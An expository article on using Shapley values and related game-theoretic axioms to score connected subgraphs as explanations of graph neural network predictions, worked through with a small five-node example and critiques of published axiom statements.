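# Shapley values for scoring connected subgraphs as explanations of graph neural network predictions

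## Graph classifiers, subgraph explanations and the Shapley value

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, made up of nodes, the edges that join them, and a list of numbers, called features, for each node. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a sentence, the nodes can be words and the edges grammatical relations. A GNN trained on labelled graphs can sort new ones into classes, such as compounds that cause mutations in bacteria or film reviews that are favourable, but its output doesn't include a reason for the class it picks. Explainers are methods for finding a reason for an individual prediction after it has been made. Some return the connected piece of the input graph that mattered most to the prediction, so they need a way to score and compare pieces. A popular choice is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd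 Shapley introduced in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it.

### From graph to class score

Most GNNs work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight published models were variants of this one scheme, and works as recent as *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) still define GNNs in much the same way. Every node starts with its features as its representation. Each layer of the network then updates all the representations at once:

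$$h_v^{(l)} = U^{(l)}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M^{(l)}\big(h_v^{(l-1)}, h_u^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector that represents node $v$ after layer $l$, and $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. The function $M$ turns each neighbour's vector into a message, and $U$ combines the sum of the messages with the node's own vector. Training sets the parameters of $M$ and $U$, which all nodes share.

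In a nitro group, a nitrogen atom is bonded to two oxygens and to the rest of the molecule, for example through a carbon. Before the first layer, the nitrogen's vector encodes only that the atom is nitrogen. After one layer, it can also reflect the two oxygens and the carbon. After two layers, the carbon's vector also depends on the oxygens, although the carbon is not bonded to them.

Some networks pool with a mean or a maximum instead of a sum. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that this choice limits which graphs a network can tell apart. A sum can preserve how many neighbours of each kind a node has, while a mean keeps only their proportions and a maximum keeps only which kinds occur.

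Each layer carries information one edge further, so after $L$ layers a node's vector depends only on the features of nodes within $L$ edges of it (its $L$-hop neighbourhood). *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) proves this by induction. If every vector at layer $L-1$ depends only on features within $L-1$ hops, then a node's vector at layer $L$, which is computed from its own previous vector and those of its neighbours, depends only on features within $L$ hops.

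To classify the whole graph, the network pools the final vectors of all nodes into one vector, a step called the readout. An output layer then turns that vector into a score for each class, and a softmax function usually converts the scores into probabilities. The readout must give the same result whatever order the nodes come in, because the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms in a molecule, have no natural order.

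Because the readout takes in every node, a prediction about a graph can depend on atoms that are very far apart. Whether distant atoms can also have a *joint* effect, beyond their separate ones, depends on the readout. Muschalik and colleagues prove that if the pooling and the output layer are both linear (a sum or a mean, followed by a weighted sum), a group of nodes can have a joint effect on the class score only if they all lie within $L$ hops of some one node. Two nodes can therefore interact at a distance of up to $2L$, through a node halfway between them. When the researchers trained a network with a two-layer, non-linear readout to recognise mutagenic molecules, they found joint effects among atoms that did not meet this condition.

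### A subgraph as the answer

Suppose a GNN has classed a molecule as mutagenic. Explaining that prediction by a subgraph means naming a part of this particular molecule that accounts for the output of this particular model. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, treat the task as a search. Their method, SubgraphX, considers connected sets of nodes together with the edges among them. Each such set is a candidate subgraph $G_i$ of the input graph $G$, and the explanation is the candidate with the best score:

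$$G^* = \underset{|G_i| \le B}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Score}(f, G, G_i)$$

The trained network is $f$, and $B$ is the maximum number of nodes in the subgraph. Without a limit, the best answer would often be the entire graph, which would be uninformative.

The explanation should describe how the model made its prediction, so chemistry or grammar matters only as far as the model has learned it. Wrong predictions can be explained in the same way. Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on Graph-SST2, a collection of 70,042 sentence graphs labelled positive or negative. For one negative sentence that the GNN had classified as positive, SubgraphX selected the words "truly going to inspire", which may well have caused the mistake.

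Yuan and colleagues restrict explanations to connected subgraphs because disconnected nodes are hard to understand and because small recurring patterns of connected nodes often determine how networks in biochemistry, ecology and engineering function. Molecules are the best example. MUTAG is a standard set of 188 molecules labeled for their mutagenic effect on a bacterium, and chemists already associate that effect with carbon rings and nitro groups, which are both connected subgraphs. An explanation made up of one oxygen and two ring carbons disconnected from it would identify neither. Earlier explainers such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges or features one by one, so their top-scoring edges can be scattered across the molecule.

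In a sentence graph, the phrase is the counterpart of the functional group. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) discusses a favourable review containing "not a bad way to spend an hour". Either "not" or "bad" alone would suggest an unfavourable review, so the two words have to stay together for the explanation to make sense.

These are good reasons, but they concern what people can use and what tends to be true in certain domains. A GNN's prediction can still depend on two separated pieces of a graph together. Requiring a connected explanation shrinks the search. For example, a path of five nodes has 31 non-empty sets of nodes, of which 15 are connected. But in larger graphs, the number of connected sets soon becomes too large to try them all.

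### Nodes as players

The choice of explanation then depends on how each candidate subgraph is scored. One could feed the candidate to the network by itself and use the output as the score, or remove it from the full graph and measure how far the output drops. Both methods take little compute, but each tests the candidate in only one context, either alone or with the rest of the graph present. Zhang and colleagues explain that a node's output on its own leaves out its interactions with other nodes. They add that if two nodes can stand in for each other, removing either one changes the output little, so their importance appears only when both are absent.

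The Shapley value uses every possible background. It is defined for a cooperative game, which consists of a finite set $N$ of players and a value function $v$. A coalition is any set $S$ of players, and $v(S)$ is what that coalition can produce without the others, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the value changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is called the player's marginal contribution to $S$. It can be large for one coalition and zero for another.

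A prediction can be treated as a game in which the nodes are the players and $v(S)$ is the network's output for the predicted class when only the nodes in $S$ are present. An edge or a whole subgraph can also be a player. "Present" needs a definition because a trained GNN requires features for every node. Yuan and colleagues use zero-filling, which sets the features of absent nodes to zero and leaves all the edges in place. Other researchers fill in average features or delete the nodes, which gives a different game.

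We also need to define the output. Yuan and colleagues use the predicted probability, while Muschalik and colleagues use the class score before the softmax, on the grounds that contributions add up naturally at that stage. A real network rarely outputs exactly zero for a blank graph, but subtracting the blank graph's output from every $v(S)$ gives $v(\emptyset) = 0$ without changing any marginal contribution.

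### The five-node example

A network small enough to compute by hand illustrates this. Its input graph is the path 1–2–3–4–5. Each node's features are a one-hot vector of five entries, with a 1 in the node's own position and 0 elsewhere, so node 3 has (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The network's single layer sums the vectors of a node and its neighbours, with a self-loop on each node to include its own vector, and feeds the total to two units. The design is a simplified relative of Xu and colleagues' Graph Isomorphism Network, which is built around the same kind of sum.

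Let $x_i$ be 1 if node $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. With zero-filling, the total at node 2 is $(x_1, x_2, x_3, 0, 0)$ and the total at node 4 is $(0, 0, x_3, x_4, x_5)$. Unit A adds the first three entries of the total and subtracts 2. Unit B adds the third and fifth entries and subtracts 1. Both units then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

At node 2, unit A therefore computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which equals 1 if nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. At node 4, unit B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_5 - 1)$, which equals 1 only if nodes 3 and 5 are both present. At every other position both units give zero. The total at node 3, for instance, is $(0, x_2, x_3, x_4, 0)$, so unit A reaches at most $2 - 2 = 0$ there and unit B at most $1 - 1 = 0$. The readout sums each unit's output over the five nodes, and the output layer multiplies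 unit A's sum by 0.6 and unit B's by 0.3. The value function is

$$v(S) = 0.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2) + 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_5 - 1)$$

The score is 0.6 if nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all present, plus 0.3 if nodes 3 and 5 are both present. The full graph scores 0.9 and the blank graph scores 0. The score can serve directly as the predicted probability, without a softmax.

Node 4's features never affect the score, since neither unit gives any weight to the fourth entry. But the signals from nodes 3 and 5 meet at node 4, which is how a one-layer network can produce a joint effect between nodes two edges apart. Zero-filling leaves node 4's edges in place even when node 4 is absent, so nodes 3 and 5 still add their 0.3 to the score without it. Deleting the node would disconnect them. Because nodes 3 and 5 are not adjacent, any candidate subgraph that includes both must also include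 node 4.

The simple scores do badly on this network. Any single node on its own gives a score of 0. Removing one node from the full graph lowers the score by 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0 and 0.3 for nodes 1 to 5 respectively. These drops add up to 2.4, but there is only 0.9 to explain.

### Averaging over joining orders

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth when the players line up in a uniformly random order. In his first example, a landlord owns a cornfield that peasants can work. Peasants without land grow nothing, so if the landlord joins after four peasants, he adds the entire crop that the four can raise. His value is the average of such crops over all the places he might take in the line.

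For $n$ players the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

MathWorld's *Shapley Value* explains that the fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ come before player $i$ in a random order. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players ahead of $i$, $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways to arrange those behind, and $n!$ orders altogether. The formula is well regarded in the field in large part because Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies a short list of fairness axioms.

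Suppose the five nodes join in the order 2, 5, 4, 3, 1. Nodes 2, 5 and 4 add nothing. Node 3 adds 0.3 because node 5 is already present, and node 1 adds 0.6 because it completes the trio. In the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, the 0.3 goes to node 5 and the 0.6 to node 2. Across all 120 orders, the 0.6 goes to whichever of nodes 1, 2 and 3 joins last. Each of them is last in a third of the orders, so each receives 0.2 on average. The 0.3 goes to whichever of nodes 3 and 5 joins later. Each is later in half the orders, so each receives 0.15 on average. Node 3 receives both shares, for a total of 0.35.

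Zhang and colleagues write the same formula as an average within an average, first over all coalitions of a given size and then over the sizes. For node 3, the average marginal contribution to coalitions of zero, one, two, three and four other nodes is 0, 0.075, 0.25, 0.525 and 0.9, respectively. The mean of these five numbers is again 0.35. This form shows that a coalition's weight depends only on its size. Zhang and colleagues object that the weight ignores whether the members are neighbours or sit at opposite ends of the graph.

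The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of nodes $n$, because the formula needs $v$ for all $2^n$ coalitions. There are 32 coalitions for the five-node path, but about a billion for a 30-atom molecule that Muschalik and colleagues use as an illustration. Their method avoids most of this work for networks with linear readouts. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) instead approximates the value function with a trained model that takes less compute to run, and calculates Shapley values from that model. Most explainers sample only some of the coalitions.

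### Splitting dividends

The shortcut that avoided listing 120 orders works for every game. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the idea behind it in 1959, and Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, gives a modern account. A coalition's dividend $d(S)$ is the part of its value that none of its smaller subsets produces:

$$d(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} d(T), \qquad d(\emptyset) = 0$$

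One builds the dividends from the bottom up. A single player's dividend is its value alone. A pair's dividend is the pair's value minus the two single values, and so on for larger sets. Adding the dividends of all the subsets of $S$, including $S$ itself, gives back $v(S)$. Harsanyi showed that if every coalition divides its dividend equally among its members, each player ends up with exactly the Shapley value:

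$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

The five-node example has only two non-zero dividends, 0.6 for {1, 2, 3} and 0.3 for {3, 5}. The coalition {1, 2, 3, 5} has value 0.9, but its dividend is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0 because the four nodes together add nothing to the contributions of {1, 2, 3} and {3, 5}.

| Node | Share of the 0.6 from {1, 2, 3} | Share of the 0.3 from {3, 5} | Shapley value |
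|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Dividends can also be negative, which happens when players duplicate one another. In another of Shapley's examples, people own single gloves, and a matching pair is worth a dollar. If one person has a left glove and two others have a right glove each, either left-right pair has a dividend of 1. All three people together still make only one pair, so their dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The owner of the left glove gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 of a dollar, and each owner of a right glove gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If a molecule had two nitro groups, either of which was enough for the prediction, and the groups were the players, their joint dividend would also be negative.

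Muschalik and colleagues, who call dividends Möbius interactions, computed them for trained networks. One network had learned to detect benzene rings, and in a molecule of 21 atoms, the largest positive dividend belonged to the set of all six carbons in the ring. The Shapley value splits this dividend equally among the six carbons and adds each carbon's share to its shares of other dividends. The resulting node values no longer show that the six atoms contributed jointly.

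The same loss occurs in the five-node example. Suppose a second network adds 0.2 if node 1 is present, 0.2 for node 2, 0.35 for node 3 and 0.15 for node 5. Its Shapley values are the same as those in the table, but when only nodes 1 and 2 are present, it gives a score of 0.4 and the original gives 0. Node values alone cannot distinguish the two networks, even though someone choosing a subgraph would want to know which one made the prediction.

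## The four fairness axioms and what each guarantees

An axiom here is a condition on the rule that turns a game into scores. Let $\phi_i(v)$ be the score that a rule gives player $i$ in the game $v$. One rule might give every node the same score, and another might score each node by how much removing it lowers the output. Each axiom excludes some rules, and a suitable set of axioms excludes all of them except the Shapley value.

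In *SAME*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2023) require scores for GNN explanations to satisfy four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, dummy and monotonicity. SAME is an explainer that can return several separate connected pieces as one explanation. To score a candidate explanation, it treats the candidate as one player and each node outside it as a separate player. If {1, 2} is the candidate in the five-node example, the players are {1, 2}, 3, 4 and 5. The axioms apply in the same way to single-node and merged players.

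### Efficiency

Efficiency requires the scores of all players to add up to the difference between the output for the full graph and the output for the blank graph:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

In the five-node example, 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.35 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.9, the score of the full graph. Ye and colleagues state the same condition with the network's output in place of $v$. Their appendix says more loosely that the scores add up to the prediction, which is true only if a blank graph gives an output of zero. If a network gives a blank graph a probability of 0.4 and the real molecule 0.95, the atoms' scores add up to 0.55. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee keep the blank output as a separate term, $\phi_0$. They call the axiom local accuracy because $\phi_0$ plus all the scores equals the model's output for the given input.

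Because of the efficiency axiom, the scores are in the same units as the prediction. Node 3's score of 0.35 means it contributes 0.35 to the class score of 0.9. The drops from removing single nodes can't be read this way because they added up to 2.4. The scores are safer to treat as amounts than as percentages, since some can be negative. For example, two nodes with scores of 1.2 and −0.3 also add up to 0.9.

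Efficiency alone does not determine how the nodes rank. A rule that gives each of the five nodes 0.18 satisfies it, as does one that gives all 0.9 to node 4, whose features never affect the output. The axiom also fixes only the sum of all five scores. The scores of nodes 1, 2 and 3 add up to 0.75, but the network outputs 0.6 when only those three nodes are present.

Lundberg and Lee have a second theorem that helps to explain the mismatch. It shows that one can also find Shapley values by regression. Give every player one number, estimate each coalition's value by adding its members' numbers to $\phi_0$, and choose the numbers that make the weighted squared error as small as possible. A coalition of $s$ out of $n$ players has the weight

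$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the estimate must match the network exactly on the blank graph and the full graph. For other coalitions, it only approximates the network's output, as with the 0.75 for nodes 1, 2 and 3. Rating a candidate subgraph by adding up its nodes' scores therefore needs a justification other than efficiency.

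### Symmetry

Two players are interchangeable if swapping one for the other never changes the output. Symmetry requires them to have equal scores:

$$v(S \cup \{j\}) = v(S \cup \{k\}) \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{j, k\} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \phi_j(v) = \phi_k(v)$$

Nodes 1 and 2 meet this condition because adding either one to any of the eight coalitions of nodes 3, 4 and 5 has the same effect on the network's output. Both score 0.2. Node 1 is at the end of the path and node 2 has a neighbour on each side, but this doesn't matter because the condition concerns only the output. Nodes 3 and 5 contribute equally to the 0.3, but they are not interchangeable because node 3 also belongs to the trio that produces the 0.6.

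Suppose a molecule has two identical nitro groups, and each group is a player. If the network's output never depends on which of the two is present, any rule that satisfies symmetry gives them equal scores, regardless of their order in the data file. However, the network may respond differently to the two groups because of the atoms around them, in which case symmetry does not require equal scores.

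When two groups tie, the size limit $B$ may still allow only one of them into the explanation. The tie also doesn't show how the groups work together, since each scores 0.5 whether either group alone is enough for an output of 1 or both are needed.

Ye and colleagues word symmetry differently. They write that, for any explanation, if two other players add equally to it, those two players have equal importance. Their printed equation, presumably because of a misprint, has the same player on both sides, so it is always true and would force all the other players to have equal importance. Even with the second player restored, the condition covers only one coalition, which is not enough to justify giving the two players equal importance.

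If the explanation is {1, 2}, neither node 4 nor node 5 adds anything to it, because both of the network's joint effects need node 3. Read literally, the property would then require nodes 4 and 5 to have the same score. But their Shapley values are 0 and 0.15, respectively, whether or not nodes 1 and 2 are merged into one player. The two nodes differ only in what they add to coalitions that contain node 3. Node 5 adds 0.3 to {3}, while node 4 adds nothing.

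The problem is where SAME puts the words "for any". The standard axiom requires a rule to treat two players equally only if they match on every coalition, whereas SAME's version requires it if they match on even one, which covers far more pairs. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which SAME cites, puts "for all $S$" inside the condition, as does *QGShap* (2025), which applies quantum computing to the Shapley values of GNN explanations. SAME's scoring formula is the Shapley formula restricted to a neighbourhood of the candidate, so the slip affects the statement of the axiom but not the scores. However, anyone who tested an explainer against the printed axiom would wrongly conclude that even exact Shapley values fail.

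### Dummy

The dummy axiom, which many authors call the null player axiom, requires a score of zero for a player that never changes the output:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \phi_i(v) = 0$$

Node 4 is the dummy in the five-node example. Its features change nothing in any of the 16 coalitions it could join, so it scores 0. Giving every node an equal share of 0.18 would break the dummy axiom.

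SAME's wording of the dummy axiom is nearly right, but it omits the empty coalition. Under this wording, a player scores zero if it adds nothing to any explanation. SAME's explanations can consist of several pieces, so "any explanation" covers every non-empty coalition. The omission causes a contradiction for a network that outputs 1 whenever at least one node is present. No node adds anything to a non-empty coalition, so every node would score 0, but efficiency requires the scores to add up to 1. No rule could meet both conditions. Including the empty coalition removes the contradiction, because every node adds 1 to it and so none is a dummy.

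The axiom guarantees a Shapley value of zero for any part that never affects the network's score, but a part with large effects can also get zero if those effects cancel. Suppose the five-node network had further units that add 0.1 to its score when node 4 is present and subtract 0.2 when nodes 4 and 5 are both present. Node 4 would then raise the network's score by 0.1 when node 5 is absent and lower it by 0.1 when node 5 is present. Node 5 comes before node 4 in half of all joining orders, so node 4's contributions average to zero. Its Shapley value would be the same as in the original network, where it has no effect. The two cases can be distinguished by the separate marginal contributions or by the dividends, which here are 0.1 for {4} and −0.2 for {4, 5}.

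Whether a player is a dummy depends on the value function as well as the network. For example, SAGE, a method from Covert and colleagues, scores a model's features by how much each improves the model's predictions over a whole dataset. In its ideal form, SAGE fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. A feature the model ignores can then receive credit because it carries information about one the model uses. Covert and colleagues remark that this may be desirable.

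For graphs, the choice between zero-filling and node deletion has a similar effect. With node deletion, nodes 3 and 5 produce their 0.3 only when node 4 is present, so the three nodes share it equally and node 4 scores 0.1 instead of the 0 it gets with zero-filling. Both scores satisfy the axiom, but the 0 describes only node 4's features, not its place in the graph.

The dummy axiom also does not exclude dummy nodes from an explanation, since a connected candidate subgraph may need a dummy such as node 4 to link nodes 3 and 5.

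### Monotonicity

Monotonicity compares the scores of one player in two games, which for GNNs usually means two networks applied to the same graph. If the player's marginal contribution in the game $v$ is at least as large as in the game $w$ for every coalition, its score in $v$ must be at least as large as its score in $w$:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \ \ge\ w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S) \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \phi_i(v) \ge \phi_i(w)$$

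Game theorists call this strong monotonicity, to separate it from weaker conditions with similar names. Lundberg and Lee call it consistency.

Suppose retraining the five-node network lowers the weight on unit A from 0.6 to 0.3. The contributions of nodes 1, 2 and 3 fall or stay the same in every coalition, so under the axiom their scores cannot rise. They fall from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25. Node 5's contributions do not change, so its score can neither rise nor fall and stays at 0.15.

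A rule that gives all nodes equal shares would fail this test. The full graph's score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, so node 5's share would drop from 0.18 to 0.12, even though the network still uses node 5 the same way. Monotonicity prevents a node's score from changing only because the network uses other nodes differently.

This guarantee applies to a node's score, not its rank. Node 5 ranked behind nodes 1 and 2 in the original network but ranks ahead of them in the retrained one. An explanation of the top three nodes could therefore gain or lose a node whose own contributions have not changed.

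The axiom compares the same player in two games. A subgraph and a larger one containing it are different players, so despite its name, the axiom does not imply that the larger one scores higher. For example, if the network subtracted 0.2 whenever node 4 was present, node 3 would score 0.35 by itself, and the candidate {3, 4}, treated as one player, would score 0.15. In a sentence graph, words such as "not" can lower the score in this way.

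Monotonicity is also of limited use for comparing real networks. Ye and colleagues write that it makes the trend of an explanation method's results consistent across well-trained networks on the same dataset, but its condition has to hold on all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions without the player. That is 16 comparisons for a node in the five-node path and more than 500 million for an atom in a 30-atom molecule. If an atom contributes more in one network than in the other for some coalitions and less for others, as could easily happen with two separately trained networks, the axiom allows the atom's score to be higher in either network.

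The formal version in SAME makes far fewer comparisons, and they are not enough. It considers only what the explanation contributes when it joins a single other player. If that contribution is at least as large in model 1 as in model 2 for every other player, the explanation's importance must be at least as large in model 1.

A counterexample has three players: an explanation $G$ and two nodes, $a$ and $b$. Model 1 always outputs 0, while model 2 outputs 1 when all three players are present and 0 otherwise. $G$ adds nothing when it joins $a$ alone or $b$ alone in either model, so the condition holds. The property would then require the Shapley value of $G$ in model 1 to be at least its value in model 2. But the value is 0 in model 1 and 1/3 in model 2, where the three players share the output equally. The condition omits the coalition {*a*, *b*}, to which $G$ adds 1 in model 2 and nothing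 in model 1.

Such cases are realistic, since functional groups in molecules commonly have three or more atoms. In the five-node example, node 1 adds nothing to any single node because it contributes only when nodes 2 and 3 are both present. Any test that checks only pairs of nodes misses joint effects of three or more.

### Shapley's theorem

Each of the four axioms leaves many rules standing. Uniqueness comes from combining them, and the best-known combination has additivity in place of monotonicity. Additivity requires the scores for a sum of two games to be the sums of the scores:

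$$\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$$

Linearity also requires that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its scores by that constant. If a molecule's class score is the average of two GNNs' scores, linearity makes each atom's score the average of its scores in the two networks. Covert and colleagues use linearity to average Shapley values for individual predictions into scores for a whole dataset.

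*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) states Shapley's 1953 theorem that a rule satisfies additivity, efficiency, dummy and symmetry if and only if it is the Shapley value. The five-node example illustrates the reasoning, since its game splits into two dividends. In the first part, the output is 0.6 if nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all present. Nodes 4 and 5 are dummies there, so they score 0. The other three are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 0.6, so each gets 0.2. In the second part, the same three axioms give nodes 3 and 5 a score of 0.15 each. By additivity, the final scores for nodes 1 to 5 are the sums 0.2, 0.2, 0.35, 0 and 0.15. Every game splits into dividends in this way, so the axioms determine the scores in every game.

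The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value* lists only three original axioms, because Shapley's efficiency axiom includes the dummy axiom. This combined axiom requires that if a coalition $T$ contains every player that affects the output, so that $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every $S$, the scores of the players in $T$ add up to $v(T)$. In the five-node example, {1, 2, 3, 5} is such a coalition, so its scores must add up to 0.9. The scores of all five nodes must also add up to 0.9, so node 4 must score 0.

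All four conditions are necessary in this theorem, because for each one there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other three. The table gives the scores that such rules produce for the five-node example.

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Plain average of marginal contributions over all coalitions | efficiency | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
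| Contributions in the single order 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | symmetry | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Equal shares for all players | dummy | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Equal shares for all players except dummies | additivity | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.9 |

The plain average is a semivalue. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains how semivalues fit within the broader family of probabilistic values, which are weighted averages of a player's marginal contributions. All probabilistic values satisfy linearity and dummy. Those that also satisfy symmetry are the semivalues, in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that also satisfies efficiency.

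Efficiency therefore indirectly affects the ranking. Node 5 ties with nodes 1 and 2 under the plain average but ranks below them under the Shapley value. Someone who wants only a ranking of nodes, and doesn't need scores that add up to the prediction, could reasonably prefer another semivalue.

*Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) weakens the dummy axiom instead of dropping it, proposing a condition that the Shapley value, equal shares and every mixture of the two satisfy. A half-and-half mixture would give node 4 a score of 0.09. Such a mixture makes sense when people divide income and want everyone to get something, but in an explanation it would credit an atom that doesn't affect the network's prediction.

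Yuan and colleagues rely on Shapley's theorem for SubgraphX. They call the Shapley value the only solution that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, linearity and dummy, and add that these axioms can guarantee the "correctness and fairness" of explanations. The theorem supports the first claim, but it has no axiom about correctness, and whether the four conditions make for a good explanation is disputed. They cite Lundberg and Lee for the list, which is slightly off because that paper states a different theorem, with local accuracy, consistency and a condition called missingness.

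Missingness, which is easy to confuse with the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the original input, such as a word that does not occur in the sentence. Node 4 is in the input graph, so missingness does not apply to it.

### Young's theorem

H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity uniquely determine the Shapley value, so additivity is unnecessary. Basteck and Huettner regard additivity as a desirable technical property with arguably less normative appeal than the other axioms. Many users of Shapley values find monotonicity easier to defend, and it is plausible to require that a node not lose credit when a network comes to depend on it more.

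Young's list omits dummy because it follows from the other three axioms. Suppose player $i$ adds nothing to any coalition in the game $v$. The player's contributions are then the same as in a game where every coalition has a value of zero, so monotonicity, applied in both directions, gives the player the same score in both games. In the zero game all players are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to zero. Each score is therefore zero, and so is player $i$'s score in $v$. The four properties in *SAME*, when stated correctly, therefore include one more than the theorem requires.

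The same kind of comparison yields all the scores in the five-node example without additivity. Node 4 is a dummy and scores 0. Nodes 1 and 2 make the same contributions as in a game with only the 0.6 for {1, 2, 3}. In that smaller game, dummy, symmetry and efficiency give them 0.2 each, so monotonicity gives them 0.2 each in the full example too. Likewise, node 5 makes the same contributions as in a game with only the 0.3 for {3, 5}, so it scores 0.15. Node 3 takes part in both joint effects, so its contributions match those in neither smaller game, but efficiency gives it the remainder, 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0 − 0.15 = 0.35.

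Games in which several players take part in several joint effects need more steps. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves the general case by changing the game a little at a time. In his three-player example, single players are worth 0, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 3, 1 and 2, and all three together are worth 3. To find player 2's score, he first raises the value of {1, 3} to 2 and the value of all three to 4. This doesn't change player 2's contributions, and it makes players 1 and 2 interchangeable. He then lowers the value of {1, 2} to 2 and the value of all three to 3. This doesn't change player 3's contributions, and it makes all three players interchangeable, so each gets 1 in this last game.

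From there we work backwards. Player 3 must also get 1 in the middle game, so players 1 and 2 split the remaining 3 and get 1.5 each. Player 2's contributions are the same in the middle game and the original one, so its original score is also 1.5, which is its Shapley value.

Symmetry, by contrast, is necessary. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, disproves Lundberg and Lee's claim that it follows from consistency in their setting. His counterexample is a rule that credits each player with the value it adds when the players join in one fixed order. If two players are each worth 1 alone and 3 together, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2, although they are interchangeable. The rule still satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. It satisfies consistency because a player's score is its contribution to one particular coalition,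 so the score cannot fall when the player's contributions to every coalition rise.

Van Batenburg also found that symmetry can conflict with missingness if it covers features that are absent from the input. Suppose feature 1 is present, feature 2 is absent, and either one alone would make the model output 1. Missingness gives feature 2 a score of zero, symmetry then gives feature 1 a score of zero, and neither score accounts for the output of 1. He fixes this by stating the conditions only for features that are present, so that "every coalition" means every coalition of those features.

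Conditions on groups of players can also be used to prove uniqueness, which is of some interest when the explanation is itself a group. Basteck and Huettner ask whether a modeller could inflate the combined score of some favoured features by shifting value among them. They call a rule reallocation-proof if this is impossible as long as the group's own value and the contributions of all outsiders stay the same. For any number of players other than two, the Shapley value is the only reallocation-proof rule that also satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and the mild condition that a group must not gain when its own value falls and nothing else changes.

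One example is a company that advertises by search, display and email. Moving 12 points of success from the joint effect of search and email to email alone leaves the combined score of those two channels unchanged, as long as display adds as much as before to every combination of the other channels. If the change also reduces what display adds to email, the combined score of search and email rises by 2. The combined Shapley score of a group of nodes therefore stays the same when credit only moves within the group, but it can change when the group interacts differently with the rest of the graph.

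All these theorems concern rules that cover a whole class of games, and the choice of class can matter. Pintér notes that Shapley's axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value on the class of games where an extra player never lowers the output, but not on the class where every extra player raises it. Young's axioms determine it on both classes. One could also question whether a rule for explaining a single trained network needs to behave well on games that no network has produced.

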